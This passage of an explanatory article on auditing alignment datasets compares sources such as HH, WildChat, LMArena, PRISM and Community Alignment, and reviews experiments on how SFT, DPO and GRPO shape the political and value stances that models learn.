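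The other 54.8% of verdicts may not all depend on ranking helpfulness above safety, because many questions have nothing to do with safety, and on those a safety scorer's preference may be close to a coin toss. If it was a coin toss on most pairs and opposed the label on all the rest, the rest would have to be just under 10% of pairs to produce 45.2% agreement. The true share of conflicts could be higher, because pairs on which safety and the label agree would offset some of them. So the result is decent evidence that a trade-off exists, but only a weak indication of how common it is.

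Medicine is a clearer case because safety matters in nearly every answer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that answers that did well in pairwise comparisons tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria, for both short and long case descriptions. Winning answers were also systematically longer.

### Writing out the principles behind the labels

Another method produces written rules instead of numerical features. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers using a list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues reversed this in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024). They started with the judgements and searched for a short list of principles that would reproduce them.

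For each pair, a language model generates principles that could explain the labelled choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles with k-means and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs and marks which answer the principle favours, or marks the principle as irrelevant. The method discards principles that are wrong more often than right, or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by correct verdicts minus incorrect ones. The top few become the constitution. To test it, the researchers give it to a model and count how many of the original choices the model reproduces.

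Language models already share many of people's preferences, so they can do well on this test without a constitution. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of human choices between answers, GPT-4o did about as well without one as with one, so a high score there wouldn't show that the principles helped. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. With principles derived from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% of the labels in a separate set. The principles had evidently captured something about the labels, but GPT-4o still disagreed with a third of them.

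Written principles are easy to compare across datasets. The researchers found that the rule "select the response that emphasizes neutrality over providing information" matched the preferred response in 58% of the PRISM pairs to which it applied, but in only 41% of those from LMArena. That fits the difference in tone that Movva and colleagues found. Both datasets favored numbered lists, at 72% and 62% respectively. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) provides an open toolkit for such comparisons, measuring the personality traits that a preference dataset encourages.

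Movva and colleagues, who developed one of the two methods, compared them using the top ten features from each in five datasets. With length controlled, 43 of their own 50 features significantly predicted the choice, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI's principles tended to be general, such as answering with creativity and clarity, and none of them showed that LMArena users favour unsafe answers. But when the researchers put both sets of features into a single equation for PKU-SafeRLHF, eight of the ten principles remained significant and only four of their own features did.

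### Correlation and cause

Neither method shows why anyone chose an answer. An answer with headings may also be better organised or more thorough, and the labeller may have cared only about that. Different constitutions can also fit the same labels equally well. Findeis and colleagues used as few as 30 pairs to explain why PRISM participants born in one region favoured a particular model. Their explanation was that these participants liked concise answers. They warn that someone could pick the explanation that fits their prejudice about a group.

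Controlling for length helps address the rival explanation that labellers simply prefer longer answers, but it can also hide a real preference. Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. If labellers value a range of viewpoints, and covering them takes more words, then controlling for length removes part of the preference the auditor wanted to measure.

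An auditor may not need to know why a feature correlates with labellers' choices to predict what a model will learn. Movva and colleagues point out that models can learn a feature that merely correlates with those choices, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) says the same of language models that act as judges. A reward model can learn to penalise sustainability even if no labeller objected to it. But describing what the labellers themselves value requires better evidence than a correlation.

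Each label records a choice between only the two answers that the labeller saw. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats this as a standard causal inference problem, since nobody observes what the same person would have chosen from a different pair. One solution is to create the missing pair. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to add more of one feature, such as jargon, while keeping others, such as length, about the same. They then had the result rewritten without the feature, so that both versions had been through the same process, and collected human choices on 100 such pairs per feature. For Community Alignment, a researcher could take the answer about formal outfits, produce versions with and without the advice to rent, and ask new labellers to choose. Repeating this with users who had asked for sustainable clothes would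 show whether people dislike the subject or only dislike seeing it when the user hasn't raised it.

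## How do sources of alignment data compare, and against what standard?

Developers collect alignment data, the examples meant to shape an assistant's behaviour, from several kinds of source, each of which covers some subjects more than others. Crowdworkers paid to provoke a chatbot ask a lot about crime, and people who visit a website to compare chatbots ask a lot about code. Whether this imbalance is a flaw depends on the standard an auditor uses, and the obvious standards often lead to different conclusions.

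### Who picks, who writes and who judges

| Source | Who picks the subjects | Who writes the answers | Who judges them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers on assignment (HH) | Workers, following Anthropic's instructions | Anthropic's models | The same workers |
| Logs of real use (WildChat) | Users | ChatGPT | Nobody |
| Logs with votes (LMArena) | Users | Two anonymous models | The same users |
| Model-written instructions (Alpaca) | A language model | A language model | Nobody |
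| Model judgements by written criteria (UltraFeedback) | Developers, from existing prompts | Several language models | GPT-4 |
| Recruited participants (PRISM) | Participants, steered towards values and controversy | 21 language models | The same participants |
| Recruited participants (Community Alignment) | Meta for some opening prompts, participants for the rest | One model, told to vary the values | Participants |

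When crowdworkers write prompts, their assignment largely determines the subjects, which is why HH has so many prompts about crime. HH also reflects the habits of very few people. Zhang and colleagues count 115 annotators for its 169,352 comparisons, which are all in English, an average of almost 1,500 per annotator.

Logs of real use contain whatever users type. *Who Defines "Best"?* reports that about 30% of prompts in LMArena's votes from April to July 2025 concerned programming and software. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings, and another 205 asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a popular way to test a chatbot. Users named a winner for 79% of the greetings, compared with 72.5% of all prompts, although the answers to greetings often barely differed. Such prompts are under 1% of the data, but their labels are close to noise. Logs probably also miss subjects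 that people don't want to share with researchers, such as an affair or a debt.

Models that write questions tend to spread them more evenly across topics than real users do. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared 1,851 model-written questions for a university information system with 322 questions from students. It measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every category has the same share and approaches 1 when a single category has everything. The model's questions scored 0.37 and the students' 0.59. The academic calendar made up 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the model's. Additional model-written questions covered more documents but didn't add the missing subjects. These questions were for testing a search system rather than for training, but alignment data could easily have the same problem.

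Developers can control the spread of topics by giving the model a list of subjects. *TaP* (2025) generates preference data from a taxonomy, which can come from a university's catalogue of undergraduate programmes. Such a catalogue would cover law and nursing well but leave out everyday subjects such as getting on with a sibling. Developers can also copy the structure of an existing dataset. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) modelled its synthetic helpfulness data on HH to compare human and synthetic data, using one language model to write the answers and another to judge them.

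Model-written data can differ in stance as well as subject. Bhatia and colleagues retrieved examples on contested topics from two SFT datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, and used a language model to classify their stances. Most of the WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples supported the topic.

Using written principles to judge answers changes which answers are preferred but not which prompts are in the dataset. If no prompt is about bereavement, a principle about kindness to the bereaved never applies. The criteria can also be incomplete. For example, none of UltraFeedback's four scores covers safety.

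### PRISM let participants choose the subjects

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* recruited 1,500 people in November and December 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They were born in 75 countries, but all had to speak English, and the sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated. The paper matched part of the sample to the British and American censuses. It also ran separate studies in 33 other countries so that the places with the most Prolific workers wouldn't dominate.

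Participants first answered a survey about themselves and how they wanted AI to behave. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two about something people around them would disagree about. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The participant then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model.

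The instructions strongly affected which topics people raised. When asked for controversy, people tended to raise gender and LGBTQ+ identity, the Israel–Palestine conflict and abortion. When asked about their values, they talked about relationships, religion and looking for a job. With no guidance, they talked about recipes, travel and popular culture. Americans asked about abortion more often than people born in any other region. The timing probably affected the topics too, since the study began less than seven weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

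PRISM overrepresents controversial subjects compared with ordinary use, because the researchers wanted subjects on which people disagree. It also has no long answers, because they told the models to stay within 50 words to keep length from influencing the ratings. The dataset therefore can't show how people would rate a detailed plan or a careful explanation of a diagnosis.

The mix of topics also affected which models people preferred. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did very well in conversations about controversial topics but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Two preference datasets with the same participants and models could therefore favour different models just because the participants discussed different topics.

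### Community Alignment varied the answers

PRISM's participants could pick any subject, but they had to choose among answers the models wrote. Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues tested how well such answers covered the values people hold. They used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the second from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (individual autonomy).

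The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, each with four possible answers. For most prompts, two answers took opposite ends of one of the two dimensions (traditional to secular, or survival to self-expressive), one was balanced, and one was the default response of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers scored a secular or self-expressive choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional or survival one as 0, and averaged each person's scores.

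People's average scores centred on the balanced middle, with a substantial minority in every corner. Twenty-one models then answered the same prompts in English, and almost all their scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as secular and as self-expressive as the lowest model scores.

Some of the spread among people must be chance. About 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so each person saw roughly 14 such prompts, or seven per dimension if the split was even. Someone who picked at random from the three scored answers seven times would average 0.5, give or take about 0.15, so random clicking would also produce averages centred on the middle. The models' averages would have clustered more tightly anyway because they covered all the prompts, but chance can't explain why 21 models ended up in the same corner.

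Developers usually get several answers by asking a model the same question repeatedly. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature didn't reliably widen the range of values in the answers, presumably because a model can reword its advice without changing it. Asking many models didn't solve the problem either, since they all tended toward the same values.

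Their solution was the instruction from the previous section, which asks one model for four varied answers at once. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction made traditional answers more common and raised the share of sets with at least one survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

For the dataset, the researchers hired 3,603 people in the same five countries through a data-labelling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. The annotators chose among four answers, both to the researchers' prompts and to their own. In the first turn, three of the answers came from the new method and the fourth was Llama's default. The annotators wrote every prompt after the first turn. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. At least ten people judged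 the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so an auditor can see how much people disagree about the same answers.

The method has some drawbacks. What counts as diverse depends on the model, and its answers sometimes included a value unrelated to the question, as in the advice on eco-friendly formal wear. How often a value appears in the answers doesn't indicate how many people hold it. None of the five countries is in Africa or the Middle East.

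### OpenAI asked the public to judge prompts it had picked

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI also had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec.

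People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI wrote proposals based on these disagreements, adopted some, and deferred or rejected others. It didn't check with the participants that the proposals reflected what they meant.

This process could show where people judged answers differently from OpenAI, but not whether they would have raised different subjects, because OpenAI chose the prompts. A participant who thought the Spec needed more on caring for elderly parents could have finished all 20 prompts without a chance to mention it. OpenAI acknowledges that its selection shaped the feedback. PRISM is more informative about subjects because its participants started their own conversations, although nobody asked them about a company's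 principles. A public process could cover both subjects and judgments by collecting questions from one group and having another judge the answers.

The 80% agreement also depends on the model that applied the Spec. OpenAI notes that the Spec leaves a lot open to interpretation and that the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec.

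### How to compare sources fairly

Audits of different datasets use different methods, so their figures can't be compared directly. The 30% figure for programming in LMArena comes from 400 clusters that a model and then people sorted into larger categories, while the groups of crimes in HH come from ten clusters of red-teaming prompts.

1. **Use one list of subjects.** *ShareChat* (2025) applied the same seven categories to conversations from five chatbot platforms. This allows comparison, but "Practical Guidance" could cover both boiling an egg and leaving a husband. The LMArena audit has 8 broad categories, 53 middle ones and 400 narrow ones, which is more useful for finding gaps. It needed human editing, because the automatic version mixed general and specific categories at the same level.
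2. **Count one unit.** The opening prompt is a sensible choice because every source has one. A PRISM conversation has 3.4 turns on average, so counting turns would give more weight to subjects that people discuss at length. Near-identical prompts should count once, with a note of how many there were.
3. **Check the classifier on every source.** A classifier that works well on crowdworkers' tidy questions may do badly on logs full of slang.
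4. **Keep the sources separate.** One analysis in *ShareChat* covers 101,989 ChatGPT conversations and 946 from Claude. A pooled figure would mostly describe ChatGPT.

The classifier check can matter a lot for rare subjects. Suppose 5% of prompts in each of two datasets are about grief. The classifier catches 90% of them in the first dataset but only 60% in the second, where people write less directly. In both, it also wrongly labels 1% of the other prompts as grief. It would report 5.45% for the first and 3.95% for the second, even though the true shares are equal. If the auditor has measured these error rates on a hand-labelled sample from each source, a standard formula corrects for them:

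true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

For the second dataset this gives (0.0395 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or 5%. The labelled sample has to include enough prompts about grief to estimate the detection rate, so a few hundred random prompts may be too few.

After sorting the prompts, the auditor can make three tables. The first gives each subject's share of the prompts, and the formulas for topic shares apply to it. The second shows, for each subject, how often the paired answers differ in stance, in values or in whether they refuse. The third shows which side the labellers chose when the answers differed. SFT data doesn't include choices between answers, so the auditor tabulates the stances and values in its answers instead.

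Abortion in PRISM shows why the tables should be separate. PRISM has a cluster of prompts about abortion, so the first table would show that the dataset covers it. But Movva and colleagues found that the paired answers differ mainly in whether they engage with the question, so an auditor could probably learn little from the other two tables about which side of the debate people favoured.

The tables of differences and winners also need a common unit. Picking one of four answers in Community Alignment amounts to making three comparisons, one with each rejected answer. A hundred such choices can become 300 training pairs, compared with 100 for the same number of choices in HH.

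### Underrepresented relative to what?

Calling a subject underrepresented implies that it should have a larger share, and there are at least four ways to decide what that share should be.

One standard is the mix of questions users ask. It suits a developer who wants a product to work well for its customers, and the developer can measure it from logs. But the users of one service aren't the public, and people may have stopped asking about subjects that chatbots handle badly. A dataset that matched the logs would then have few examples of the subjects on which chatbots need to improve. Under this standard, a question about a font also counts as much as a question about an overdose.

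Another standard is the harm that mistakes do. A simple version ranks subjects by

number of questions × chance of a bad answer × harm per bad answer

Suppose that out of 100,000 questions, 30,000 are about programming and 200 are about doses of medicine, and that 5% of the answers on each are bad. If a bad programming answer does one unit of harm and a bad dose does 500, the total harm is 1,500 units from programming and 5,000 from doses. By this standard, the subject with 0.2% of the questions deserves more attention than the one with 30%. If a bad dose does only 100 units of harm, the order reverses, and there is no agreed way to choose between 100 and 500. Adding examples on a subject also doesn't necessarily reduce the harm. Much of HH concerns dangerous subjects, but Chehbouni and colleagues found few good answers among those marked harmless.

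Public opinion is a third possible standard, but people disagree about how much values should matter. In PRISM's survey, participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of an AI reflecting their values at 54 on average, and those ratings varied widely.

Which members of the public a developer asks also matters. PRISM simulated letting different groups of 100 Americans choose a single model for everyone. Compared with a representative group, an all-white group seemed to pick models that the whole population rated slightly higher on average but that non-white participants rated lower. American participants preferred even the most popular model to the other three on offer only 45% of the time.

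The fourth standard is what the developer has promised. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

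An auditor can turn some of these promises into checks on a dataset. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. It may take a side if the user explicitly asks, but it shouldn't guess which side the user wants to hear. So the auditor could find pairs in which one answer flatters the user's opinion and the other is even-handed, and check that the even-handed one is labelled as better when the user hasn't asked for a particular side. In the new Spec, OpenAI has also dropped most of its detailed style rules and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. Community Alignment's labels strongly favour lists over paragraphs, so a model that learned this as a general rule would adapt badly to the minority who prefer paragraphs.

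A specification is easier to check against than public opinion because it is written down, but it still needs interpretation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict. He complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show what to do in hard cases. He also objects to OpenAI removing "love humanity" and "be curious" as matters of style, because he thinks they are more than that. After that removal, a dataset with no curiosity in it could pass an audit that it would have failed under the old Spec.

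The developer writes this standard and can rewrite it, so it tests consistency rather than whether the values are good. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI does invite the public to say where they disagree with the balance it has struck. The company admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. The Spec describes behaviour, so it doesn't set how many training examples any subject should have.

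Here is how two of the datasets do against each standard, based on the audits so far.

| Standard | LMArena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| What users ask | Passes for its own visitors, apart from greetings and test questions | Fails, because the researchers steered two-thirds of conversations towards values or controversy |
| Harm from mistakes | Fails on labels, since voters often punish appropriate refusals | Unclear, since it covers sensitive subjects but only with very short answers |
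| What the public thinks matters | Fails, because a third of it reflects programmers' interests | Partly passes, for paid English speakers in late 2023 |
| OpenAI's October 2026 Spec | Conflicts with harm minimisation | Mostly fits the objectivity default, since participants favoured neutral answers |

No single standard seems good enough for every decision. The developer's specification is the natural standard for deciding which answer should be preferred, because users have been told to expect it. The likely harm of mistakes is a better guide to which subjects need extra examples, and usage logs can guide how much coverage the other subjects get. Public opinion is most useful as a check on the specification itself. An auditor who reports that religion is underrepresented should at least name the standard in the same sentence.

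### Should opposing views get equal space?

None of these standards determines how much space each side of a contested subject should get. There is a good case for equal shares. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, expects people to get most of their political information from AI soon, so any lean in the answers could affect politics. He thinks accuracy isn't enough, because true facts can still mislead, and that "objectivity" is too vague. He instead proposes "maximum equal approval", which means that as many people as possible on each side should say an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who approve should be the same on both sides.

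A statistical argument also supports giving views equal space among the answers that labellers see. Suppose 10% of people hold a view and 10% of answers express it. If a developer pairs answers at random, 18% of the pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) will contain exactly one answer with that view, and only those pairs can show whether people prefer it. If half the answers express it, 50% of the pairs will. Labellers can still reject the view each time, so offering it more often doesn't amount to endorsing it.

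The first objection to balancing sides is that someone has to decide which sides to include, and any view left out gets no space. Americans often treat abortion as a dispute between two camps, but an argument about housing can have five or more positions, and the camps in India may differ from those in Italy.

Equal space is also a bad rule for questions of fact. A dataset shouldn't have as many answers claiming that vaccines cause autism as answers explaining that they don't. Approval doesn't solve this, because people who believe a conspiracy theory may withhold approval from any accurate answer about it. OpenAI's survey found some of its largest disagreements on this kind of content.

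Even for questions of value, requiring equal approval can lower approval on both sides. Suppose 80% of one side and 60% of the other think an answer treats them fairly, while 55% of each side say the same of a vaguer answer. The vaguer answer is better under a strict reading of Stray's rule. Allowing a small gap between the two percentages would avoid the worst cases, but someone would have to decide how large the gap can be.

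In SFT data, 50 answers in favour of immigration and 50 against have the same average stance as 100 answers that each set out both positions. But the first set contains no even-handed answers, so a model that imitated it might argue for whichever side the question's wording suggested. Under OpenAI's Spec, the second set would be much better for training a model to answer users who haven't asked for a side.

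Equal space makes most sense for the answers that developers offer to labellers on questions of value, where it has few drawbacks and makes more preferences measurable. It is much harder to justify as a quota for the answers that labellers prefer.

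## Does a dataset's make-up determine the values a model learns?

A dataset's answers can strongly affect the stances a model takes, but a list of the dataset's topics predicts those stances poorly. The same data can also have very different effects depending on the training method and the starting model. Researchers have tested this by training models on known data and then prompting them with opinion questions.

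### Two ordinary datasets

Bhatia and colleagues took the opening prompts from PRISM and picked 11 topics on which people clearly disagree, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o reworded statements as questions and removed the factual ones. The researchers then sampled 50 questions per topic, for 550 in all. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92% of them.

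They fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3, on WildChat and separately on Alpaca. Neither dataset was built to teach values. The table shows how the models' stances on immigration changed. A value of +0.38 means a rise of 38 percentage points.

| Model | Neutral, after WildChat | Neutral, after Alpaca | Support, after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | +0.38 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
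| Llama 3 8B | +0.36 | +0.01 | +0.13 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.36 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.31 | −0.07 | +0.07 |

These changes broadly match WildChat's mostly neutral answers and Alpaca's mostly supportive ones. When asked about free and fully legal abortion after training on WildChat, Llama 3 3B said it had no personal opinions and described both sides. After training on Alpaca, it said yes and called abortion a decision for a woman and her doctor.

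The researchers think the models picked up their neutrality from GPT-3.5, an older chatbot that tended to avoid taking sides. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in WildChat, while users chose the subjects.

The size of the effect depended on the topic. Training on WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's share of neutral answers by 0.73 on abortion but by only 0.14 on racism. The racism scores may be unreliable, because they show training on Alpaca increasing the model's support for racism by 0.13. It seems more likely that GPT-4o sometimes counted an answer about how serious racism is as "support".

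The changes were also fast. Fine-tuning on WildChat brought Llama 3 3B's neutral share close to its peak on every topic within the first 9% of training. The researchers saved their first copy of the model at about that point, so the change may have happened sooner.

This experiment shows that the choice of SFT dataset matters, but not which property is responsible. WildChat supplied 255,751 training examples and Alpaca 46,801, and the two also differ in subjects and style.

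### The value gap in preference data

Bhatia and colleagues then took a Llama 3 3B model already trained on WildChat and trained it further on UltraFeedback or HH. They compared proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common way to train a model with a reward model's scores, with DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference copy of the model and trains it to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by a set margin.

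SFT raised the neutral share on abortion by 0.73, and preference training on UltraFeedback then lowered it by between 0.05 and 0.13, depending on the algorithm. The researchers conclude that SFT generally sets a model's values and that preference training rarely changes them. Their results for climate change fit this conclusion less well, because SFT raised the neutral share by 0.25 and SimPO then lowered it by 0.24.

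Their explanation for the small changes is that standard preference data has a small "value gap", meaning that the chosen and rejected answers take similar stances. They measured the distance between the two answers' stance probabilities. Suppose the chosen answer has probabilities of 0.1 for support, 0.8 for neutral and 0.1 for oppose, and the rejected answer has 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The distance is

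√(0² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14

The maximum distance is √2, or about 1.41, when one answer certainly supports the topic and the other certainly opposes it. In both UltraFeedback and HH, most pairs had a distance close to zero. DPO or a reward model can learn little about stance from such pairs.

Two answers about immigration can take the same side and still differ in honesty or in how much padding they contain, so this is consistent with the finding that 82.3% of preference pairs differ on at least one of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution.

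To test their explanation, the researchers made a dataset with a wide gap. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH and had a large Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset, the supportive answer was always labeled as chosen, and in the other the labels were reversed. The results below are for Qwen3 4B on immigration.

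| Algorithm | SFT dataset | Change in support when support is chosen | Change in opposition when opposition is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | WildChat | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| DPO | WildChat | +0.56 | +0.16 |
| SimPO | WildChat | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| PPO | Alpaca | +0.07 | +0.37 |
| DPO | Alpaca | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| SimPO | Alpaca | +0.06 | −0.02 |

Preference training can therefore change a model's stances if the paired answers disagree. DPO on the supportive version changed the Llama model's answer on abortion from having no opinion to supporting free access without restrictions. DPO was generally better at strengthening a stance the model already tended to take than at introducing one it rarely took.

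The researchers say PPO largely preserves the values set by SFT, which they attribute to its penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Weakening the penalty did allow larger changes. But PPO raised the Alpaca-trained model's opposition to immigration by 0.37, more than DPO did. One possible reason is that PPO can reward only answers the model writes itself. A model that nearly always stays neutral produces few opposing answers to reward, while a model that takes sides may produce more.

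The researchers also used the recommended settings for each method, so DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was 20 times higher than the other two. Some of DPO's larger effect may come from this difference rather than from the algorithm.

### Mixing two groups' opinions

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more controlled experiment, separate from the study that used Anthropic's 66 values. The researchers started with OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, and kept those on which the majority answers of two groups fell on opposite sides of the scale. There were 200 such questions for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and 104 for evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

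Half the questions in each set were "covered", meaning the training data included 25 rewordings of each. The researchers used the other half only for testing. For each pair of groups, they made 11 versions of the training data, in which the share of answers based on the first group's opinions ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The questions and the number of examples were the same in every version, so a topic count would give identical results for all 11, as it did for datasets A and B in the earlier immigration example.

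The researchers measured which group a trained model sided with using an agreement score:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of test questions on which the model gave the first group's majority answer, and n₂ is the number on which it gave the second group's. A score of 0.5 means that it agreed with both equally often. If p is the first group's share of the training answers, the amplification score is

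agreement − p, when p is above 0.5
p − agreement, when p is below 0.5

A positive amplification score means the model's answers were more lopsided than its training data. For example, after SFT on data with 60% Democratic answers, Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 0.72 on the covered questions. Its amplification score was 0.72 − 0.60, or +0.12.

The researchers compared SFT alone with four longer training paths that added DPO, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to the same question, eight in this case, and each answer gets a reward. The method compares each reward with the group's average:

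advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. In this experiment, the rewarded answer for each question was the first group's with probability p and the second group's otherwise.

The table shows the published amplification scores in percentage points, averaged over three models and three pairs of groups. In the longer paths, every stage before the last used a balanced mix.

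| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, every path amplified the imbalance on average, and paths that ended in GRPO did so least. On uncovered questions, the models still moved towards the majority in the data, but by less than its share, so the scores were negative. For the two parties, Llama 3.1 8B's agreement score was on average 35.5 points away from an even split on covered questions and 18.8 points away on uncovered ones. For the two education groups, the distances were 37.3 and 9.2 points. Opinions may have spread further for the parties because someone's party helps to predict their views on many other subjects.

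Some of the amplification comes from the scoring. If a model trained on the 60% Democratic data gave every Democratic answer a probability of 60%, it would match its data exactly. But its most likely answer would always be the Democratic one, so its agreement score would be 1. When the researchers compared full probabilities instead, the amplification was smaller, especially for SFT, but still present. It mostly disappeared when they trained the models to write out their reasoning before answering.

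Diluting the opinions with other data made little difference. The researchers added up to five general-knowledge exam questions for every opinion example, which reduced opinions to as little as a sixth of the SFT data. Amplification fell slightly with the first addition but didn't consistently fall further. Examples about a subject can therefore have a large effect on a model's opinions about it even when they make up a small share of the dataset.

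All of this has a serious flaw as evidence about values, though, because the models had partly learned to pick certain option numbers. When the researchers reversed the order of the options at test time, the effect mostly reversed too. In the covered religion questions, for example, the evangelical majority's answer had a higher number than the other group's 67% of the time, so a habit of picking high numbers would look like agreement with evangelicals. This is a particular concern for the uncovered questions, whose answers the models hadn't seen. Bhatia and colleagues' experiment avoids the problem because its models wrote free-form answers.

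### Rebalancing a model that already leans one way

A developer who finds that a model favours one group might try training it further on balanced data. Liu and colleagues found that this works with SFT but less reliably with the other methods. They began with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been trained only on Republican answers and had a Democratic agreement score of 0.00.

- With a second round of SFT, a half-and-half mix was enough to bring the model close to an even split.
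- With DPO, the new data had to be about 70% Democratic.
- With GRPO, the model still leaned Republican even when the researchers rewarded only Democratic answers.

GRPO's formula reinforces only answers that score better than average, which probably explains its failure. If all eight of the model's answers are Republican and only a Democratic one would earn a reward, all eight get zero and there is nothing to reinforce.

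Models that had been through both DPO and GRPO were often even harder to rebalance. When GRPO came last, no mix could produce an even split from 4 of the 11 starting points for Llama, 5 for Qwen and 8 for OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. The learning rate may again be a factor, since it was 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO or GRPO.

Even a successful correction can be easy to reverse. The researchers took models trained first to favour Republican answers and then Democratic ones, and undid half of the second stage's changes to their parameters. On average, 59% of the models' Democratic answers flipped to Republican ones. When both stages had favoured the same party, at most 1% of answers flipped. Two models that give the same answers can therefore differ in how easily those answers are reversed, and an audit of only the most recent dataset wouldn't explain why.

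### Preferences can pass through data with no opinions in it

Developers often train a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues selected pairs of teachers with opposite leanings and had them answer questions that didn't ask for an opinion: 5,000 each from standard tests of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained three small models on those answers.

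The students still leaned slightly in their teachers' directions. On covered questions, the agreement scores of opposing teachers differed by an average of 62.8 points, while those of their students differed by 1.5, 3.6 or 5.6 points, depending on the student model. Some of the students' difference could come from a habit of picking certain option numbers, because one of the three tests used the same numbering as the opinion questions. But a difference also appeared in students trained only on mathematics solutions, which had no numbered options.

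These effects are small. In a separate check, retraining a model with a different random seed typically changed its agreement score by 1 to 8 points, so the difference between any two students could easily be chance. But the average difference was positive for every student model, test and pair of groups, which is harder to attribute to chance. Sorting the mathematics data by topic would not reveal this difference to an auditor, because all of the data would be classed as mathematics.

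### Training on one topic and testing on others

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small Meta model, to match the full distribution of Americans' answers to Pew surveys instead of just the majority answer. The surveys covered eight topics, including politics, religion, gender, the environment and COVID-19. To study how opinions carry over between topics, Jo trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others, measuring how much probability would have to move along the answer scale, and how far, for the model's answers to match the public's.

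Training on one topic improved the match on the other topics in nearly every case. The largest improvements were on trust in institutions after training on COVID-19 or politics, and on everyday uses of technology after training on technology companies and AI. Jo concludes that opinions carry over more between related topics.

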